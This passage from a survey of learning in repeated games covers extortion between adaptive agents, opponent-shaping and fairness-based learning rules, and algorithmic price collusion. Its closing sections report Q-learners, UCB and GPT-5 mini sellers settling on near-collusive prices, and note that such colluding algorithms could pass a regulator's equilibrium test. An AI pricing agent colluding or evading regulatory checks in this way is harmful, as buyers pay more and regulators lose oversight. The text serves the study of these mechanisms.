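2. **Agents that adapt are open to extortion.** The researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to cooperate just enough to draw cooperation from the frozen one, and took the larger share of the reward.
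3. **Two extorters push each other towards cooperation.** When two of the new agents met, each made cooperation worthwhile for the other. They cooperated more as the game went on, and further training strengthened the tendency.
4. **Mixed training combines these pressures.** The fixed strategies force agents to keep adapting, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners. The learners' attempts to extort one another then lead them to cooperate.

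The donation game helps explain the third step. An extorter that cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects, has r = 0.6. If both players do this when b = 2 and c = 1, each partner's r is above c/b = 0.5, so each player gains by cooperating more. Two constant defectors have no such incentive, because r = 0 for both. But the third step wasn't reliable with A2C. Pairs of extorters first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection.

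The second step also tests switching, and the adaptive agent fails the test. With A2C, the extorter earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With the other method, it earned about 0.9, which was an unfair share but less than it would have earned from full mutual cooperation.

Weis and colleagues report no such test for the agents that had learned to cooperate in the mixed population. These agents had trained against other learners that tried to extort them, which may have made them harder to exploit. But they also had to keep adapting to fixed strategies, and an extorter can use one.

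Their theory doesn't settle the question either. It shows that if the prediction-based agents reach a state where they perfectly predict the games they actually play, that state is consistent with a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is a best reply according to the agent's own model. The model need not be accurate about actions that the agent never takes, and the proof fills these gaps by assuming the worst possible reward. An agent could therefore avoid a deviation that would increase its reward.

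### Training against exploiters

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, included exploiters in training. Their method, DUOS, trains a neural network to serve as a learning rule. After each match, the network takes the agent's own experience and payoff table as input and outputs changes to the agent's probability of cooperating after each outcome. Once trained, the rule stays fixed and doesn't require access to the opponent's strategy, parameters or rewards.

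Initial training uses series of 100 matches, each starting from a random strategy. The opponent is a copy of the agent in 40% of series and an ordinary gradient learner in another 40%. In the remaining 20%, it almost always cooperates or almost always defects. In each of six further rounds, the researchers freeze the rule, train an exploiter to earn as much as possible against it, add the exploiter to the pool of opponents, and continue training the rule. The exploiter chooses its strategy after seeing the agent's current one.

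DUOS ranked first in both average score and self-play in a tournament covering the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt, Coins and a zero-sum game, after Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores to make the games comparable. This doesn't rule out that a player facing DUOS could gain by switching from DUOS to another algorithm, because the best reply to DUOS may do badly against the other algorithms and so rank low.

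The self-play part of the training isn't purely selfish. The procedure credits both copies with the average of their returns, so neither gains by taking reward from the other. To set how often the rule practises against each exploiter, the procedure scores exploiters by how little DUOS earns against them, not by how much they earn. The two measures agree in a zero-sum game but can differ in the prisoner's dilemma. There, a constant defector can hold DUOS to a low payoff and still earn less than it would by cooperating. An extorter that leaves DUOS with more can earn more than it would by cooperating, and a learning equilibrium has to remove that gain.

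## Which learning rule survives when players can choose

In a learning equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone. But a population might still not adopt the algorithm, or might abandon it once variants appeared. Evolutionary game theorists study these possibilities with models in which players meet at random and rules with higher average payoffs become more common, because successful players have more offspring or attract more imitators.

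### Neutral variants

Let a(X, Y) be the long-run average payoff of a player who uses rule X against a partner who uses rule Y. In a symmetric two-player game, rule R is in equilibrium with itself if a(S, R) ≤ a(R, R) for every alternative rule S. Evolutionary stability also requires that if S does as well against R as R does, then R does better against S than S does against itself, or a(R, S) > a(S, S). Otherwise a few players using S have no disadvantage, and their numbers can grow by chance.

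Tit-for-tat meets only the equilibrium condition. In the dilemma with prison sentences, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators all get −1 against themselves and each other, so the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes how this drift lets defectors spread. A constant defector gets −2 against tit-for-tat and 0 against an unconditional cooperator. If tit-for-tat players make up a share x of the population, a rare defector averages −2x, which is more than the −1 other players get once x falls below one half. Tit-for-tat's greater complexity may also lower its payoff, and then unconditional cooperation spreads even without random drift.

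Foolproof Cooperative Learning (FCL) has a similar neutral variant, which omits the value tables used for punishment. This variant would earn the same as FCL among FCL players and need less computing, but defectors could exploit it.

Constant defection has the same weakness. A tit-for-tat player among constant defectors averages −2 in the long run, as they do, but two tit-for-tat players who meet get −1 each. So tit-for-tat can spread once a few players adopt it.

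*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) credits Boyd and Lorberbaum with showing that no pure (deterministic) strategy in the repeated dilemma is evolutionarily stable when several kinds of mutant can appear together. But *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports that mutation made cooperative equilibria more robust to neutral invasion. One possible reason is that mutation keeps some defectors in the population. Without defectors, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation earn the same payoff. If defectors make up 1% of the population, tit-for-tat averages 0.01 more, because it gets −2 against them instead of −3.

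### A rule that weighs the total against fairness

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) asked whether selfish learning would survive this kind of competition. Their players use memory-one strategies, which consist of a probability of cooperating in the first round and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Occasionally, a player considers a new strategy, in which each probability may differ from its current value by up to 0.1. A selfish learner adopts the new strategy if it would raise the learner's payoff against the partner's current strategy.

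The alternative is fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), which has two aims. An FMTL player sometimes adopts a new strategy only if it raises the players' total payoff, and otherwise only if it brings their payoffs closer together. The probability that it goes by the total is

ω = exp(−g² / 2σ²),

where g is the current gap between the two payoffs and σ sets how much inequality the player tolerates. With σ = 0.1, ω is 100% when payoffs are equal, 61% at a gap of 0.1, 14% at 0.2 and 1% at 0.3. FMTL never asks whether a change is good for the player who uses it. It does have to know how a change would affect both players' payoffs, so it needs some form of monitoring, as FCL does.

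McAvoy and colleagues simulated 100,000 pairs from random starting strategies in the donation game, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. When both players were selfish learners, about 6% of pairs ended up cooperating and nearly all the rest defected. When one player used FMTL, over 99% of pairs ended up cooperating. FMTL pairs could also escape mutual defection when both players started out always defecting, which two selfish learners never did.

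#### How one player changes the other's incentives

Suppose both players begin by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the FMTL player looks for a higher total payoff and starts to cooperate occasionally. If it cooperates in 10% of rounds while its partner still defects, it gets −0.1 and its partner gets 0.2. With a gap of 0.3, the FMTL player almost always looks for a fairer strategy instead, so a partner who keeps defecting can't exploit it much.

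A new strategy may change several probabilities at once, so the FMTL player's response to cooperation shifts even while its partner is still defecting. Eventually, it responds so much more generously to cooperation than to defection that its selfish partner gets a higher payoff by cooperating. The partner then starts to cooperate, and as the gap between their payoffs closes, the FMTL player accepts further increases in their total payoff.

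Players need to care about both the total payoff and fairness. In the same game, a player who cared only about the total usually ended up cooperating with a partner who defected. A player who cared only about fairness got equal but low payoffs, and one who combined fairness with its own payoff did about as badly as a selfish learner.

#### Games in which one player can't raise the total

This mechanism works only if a single player can raise the total by cooperating. The table shows how often pairs reached the highest total in eight games and which rule spreads when players judge the rules by their eventual results.

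| Game | Two selfish learners | One selfish learner, one FMTL player | Rule that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | Over 99% | FMTL |
| Dilemma where taking turns gives the highest total | 5% | Over 99% | FMTL |
| Dilemma where a lone cooperator lowers the total | 3% | 20% | FMTL |
| Stag Hunt where a lone stag hunter raises the total | 63% | 90% | FMTL |
| Stag Hunt where a lone stag hunter lowers the total | 38% | 60% | FMTL |
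| Chicken where mutual cooperation gives the highest total | 25% | 98% | FMTL |
| Chicken where taking turns gives the highest total | Over 99% | Over 99% | Nearly neutral |
| Hero game | Over 99% | Over 99% | Nearly neutral |

In one of the Stag Hunts, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. When both are hunting hares, a single player switching to the stag lowers their total from 4 to 3, so even two FMTL players can get stuck hunting hares. FMTL still spreads in this game because pairs that include an FMTL player are less likely to settle on hares.

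In the hero game, the players earn the highest total payoff when they choose different actions. There are two ways to do this, and each player prefers a different one. Two selfish learners nearly always reached the highest total, but they shared it equally in only 32% of runs. With one FMTL player, the payoffs were equal in over 99% of runs. This fairness gives FMTL no evolutionary advantage because selection acts on average payoffs. A selfish learner is as likely to get the good role as the bad one, so its average is already as high as possible.

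McAvoy and colleagues tuned σ separately for each game, mostly by choosing the value that earned an FMTL player the most against a selfish learner. A designer who doesn't know the game can't do that, but a single value of 0.25 gave similar results.

### When players can change their learning rule

To study competition between the rules, McAvoy and colleagues measured each rule's average payoff against itself and against the other after n learning steps. They then let the share x of FMTL players change according to the replicator equation,

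dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_F − f_S),

where f_F and f_S are the average payoffs of FMTL players and selfish learners in the current population. The number n, which they call the learning horizon, measures how long players stick with a learning rule before judging it. The payoff at step n is all that counts, so losses along the way drop out.

If players change rules about as often as they change strategies, n is small and selfish learning wins, because an FMTL player's early attempts at cooperation lower its payoff before its partner has had time to respond. In the donation game, selfish learning took over whenever n was below about 20. Between about 20 and 60 steps, either rule could persist if it was common enough to begin with. Beyond 60 steps, FMTL took over even from a starting share of 0.1%.

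With a long horizon, selfish learners who mostly meet each other earn only about 0.06 per round, because few pairs cooperate. An FMTL player in the same population earns nearly 1. Its selfish partners earn at least as much as it does in each encounter, but most selfish learners never meet an FMTL player. Once FMTL is common, the remaining selfish learners also earn nearly 1, so they have little incentive to change.

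#### Why getting ahead of one's partner matters

McAvoy and colleagues also prove a general result, using reasoning similar to that behind Feldman and colleagues' copycat strategy. Suppose two players who both use rule R reach the highest possible total payoff in a symmetric game. If a player using rule S earns no more than an opponent using R, the S player gets at most half of that total, so a player facing R gains nothing by switching from R to S. R is therefore either stable against S or neutral.

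The result applies only to rules that don't get ahead of R, and the evolutionary contest included only one rival, selfish learning. Other rivals may be harder to deal with. McAvoy and colleagues describe a coercive rule whose user aims for twice its partner's payoff and then raises the total. Against a selfish learner, it earned 1.18 and its partner 0.59, so it does better than FMTL against such learners. Two coercive players can't both get twice as much as the other unless both get nothing, so the rule should do worse as it becomes common. Because the contest didn't include this rule, FMTL's success against selfish learners doesn't show that it would beat coercion.

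An experiment with people suggests that a concern for fairness makes coercion less profitable. Participants played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without being told that their opponent was a computer program. One treatment used a strongly extortionate program and another used a strongly generous one. In both, a participant who raised the program's payoff by three cents raised their own by one, so the best reply was to cooperate in every round. Cooperation began at 31% with both programs and rose to 85% with the generous one, but only to 33% with the extortionate one. A selfish learner would have learned to cooperate with either. The difference in cooperation disappeared in a related experiment where people knew they were playing against a computer.

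#### Better learners can leave everyone worse off

The outcome of such a contest depends heavily on the available alternatives. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) let only one trait evolve, a learner's sensitivity to payoffs, β. Their learners choose between single actions and have no memory of earlier rounds. A learner switches to its other action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β·d)), where d is the payoff it would gain by switching. At β = 0 it switches half the time, and at high β it nearly always takes the better action.

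In prisoner's dilemmas, the learners' sensitivity, β, often rose without limit. A more sensitive learner defects more often, so it earns more than a less sensitive partner. But when all learners become more sensitive, they all earn less. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the formula gives each of two equally sensitive learners 0.5 per round at β = 0, 0.12 at β = 2 and less than 0.01 at β = 5.

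In Chicken, a noisy learner can have the advantage. In Couto and colleagues' example, a player who swerves while the other goes straight gets only 0.1. A noisy learner with β = 2 in this position still switches to going straight 45% of the time, although it then gets 0. Its more sensitive partner responds by swerving, and the noisy learner gets 1.5. Like a bully, it profits because its partner adapts. Sensitivity therefore often settled at a finite level in this kind of game, even though higher sensitivity carried no penalty.

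### Sellers and their customers

Researchers studying pricing algorithms have applied the same idea to larger sets of learning rules. They simulate every pairing of rules, put the average payoffs in a table and look for Nash equilibria of the game with those payoffs, as Clifton and Riché did for learning tit-for-tat.

Sellers who cooperate to keep prices high are colluding against buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which two sellers with no costs choose whole-number prices from 0 to 6. If the lower price is p, buyers purchase 6 − p units from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. If both charge 1, they earn 2.5 each, and neither can gain by undercutting. If both charge 3, they earn 4.5 each, but a seller who drops to 2 takes the whole market and earns 8. The sellers therefore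 face a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means both charging 3.

We can measure the buyers' benefit as the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, roughly (6 − p)²/2 at price p. Raising the price from 1 to 3 reduces this benefit from 12.5 to 4.5, so the buyers lose 8 while the sellers gain 4 in total. An algorithm that aims for the highest total benefit would pick the price of 3 if it counted only the sellers, and a lower price if it also counted the buyers.

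#### Choosing the settings of a Q-learner

Carissimo and colleagues let each seller's designer choose a Q-learner's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor. Each parameter had ten possible values, giving 1,000 settings per seller and a million pairings. Each pairing was run 40 times for 40,000 rounds, and the score was the average profit over all rounds, including those spent learning.

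The resulting game had a single equilibrium, in which both designers chose the same settings. The Q-learners explored in about 28% of rounds and gave the future little weight, with a discount factor of 0.22. Their prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The pairings with the highest profits matched a fast learner that explored a great deal with a slow, cautious learner that earned more. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive pricing requires designers to coordinate their settings. They also argue that letting exploration decline over time, as most earlier studies did, isn't a best reply, but their table doesn't test this because it includes only constant exploration rates.

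The result also depends on when the players are scored. Carissimo and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores based only on the pricing rules the Q-learners ended with, so exploring no longer lowered a player's score. The equilibrium settings changed sharply, with the discount factor rising to 0.99 and the exploration rate to 44%. They don't report the resulting prices, so it is unclear whether the change made collusion more likely. The standard condition for a learning equilibrium, which uses long-run averages, is closer to this second kind of scoring.

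#### Algorithms with earlier training

Companies may train their algorithms before using them. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, first trained pairs of algorithms with no limit on time or cost, then matched them with partners they hadn't trained with. A designer chose a type of trained policy and how quickly it would adapt to its new partner. Some types colluded only with their training partners, and others also colluded with an opponent that had learned the best reply to them. Collusion is measured on a scale from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for full collusion.

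For Q-learners with equal costs, one equilibrium reached about 70% after 10,000 rounds. In this equilibrium, both designers combined an exploitable policy with fast adaptation. Another equilibrium, in which designers chose at random among several options, reached about 50%. If a seller changes its price every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds take about three months.

Shorter horizons reduced collusion. A horizon of 3,000 rounds, or about a month, left less time to recover from being exploited, and designers moved towards more robust policies. Collusion also fell when the Q-learners started with pessimistic estimates of future profit, and it disappeared when one seller had lower costs, because that seller did better by competing. A study that Luo and colleagues cite found high collusion between sellers with even more unequal costs, but it gave both sellers the same algorithm settings instead of letting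 each choose its own.

Designers who chose among versions of UCB, an algorithm that favours prices with high or uncertain estimated profits, reached more collusive equilibria than those who chose among Q-learners. But when Luo and colleagues added an untrained Q-learner to the UCB options, it was a best reply to most of them and became part of the equilibrium. A group of algorithms can therefore look stable only because the table leaves out a different kind, which limits what such tables can show about a learning equilibrium.

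Luo and colleagues also tested language models over 50 rounds with four price levels. Two of the six strategies they compared formed equilibria close to full collusion. Both used GPT-5 mini with a record of earlier play against a cooperative but robust partner. One could restore high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly trying a high price. Without such a record, the model usually priced competitively.

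#### Slow learning as a way to keep prices high

*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) proves results for sellers who choose only how fast their algorithms learn. Each algorithm follows the gradient of its own profit in a prisoner's dilemma with a high and a low price, so both sellers always end up charging the low price. An algorithm's score is its discounted profit over the whole learning path.

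How fast designers want their algorithms to learn depends on whether a seller gains more by undercutting a high-priced rival or a low-priced one. If undercutting a high-priced rival gains at least as much, faster learning is always better, so no equilibrium exists unless there is a maximum speed. If undercutting a low-priced rival gains more, a seller that learns quickly also makes its rival cut prices sooner. For some payoffs and starting prices, both designers then choose slow algorithms in equilibrium.

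In the paper's example, two sellers earn 8 each if both charge the high price and lose 1 each if both charge the low price. If they charge different prices, the low-price seller earns 9 and the other loses 3. When both start by charging the high price 90% of the time and the discount rate is 1, the equilibrium learning rate is about 0.48. The sellers then take about 2.5 units of time to reach the low price, and the period after that carries only about 8% of the weight in their scores. A long-run average would count only that final period, so every pair of learning rates would give the same score and neither seller could gain by changing its rate.

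These results make pricing algorithms harder to regulate. Carissimo and colleagues propose that regulators check whether sellers' settings are best replies to each other. If they aren't and prices are high, regulators would treat this as evidence that the designers colluded. But the colluding Q-learners that Luo and colleagues found were in equilibrium among the available options, so they could pass this test. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues add that regulators can't rely on prices eventually becoming competitive, because slow algorithms can keep them high for much of the time that matters to the sellers.
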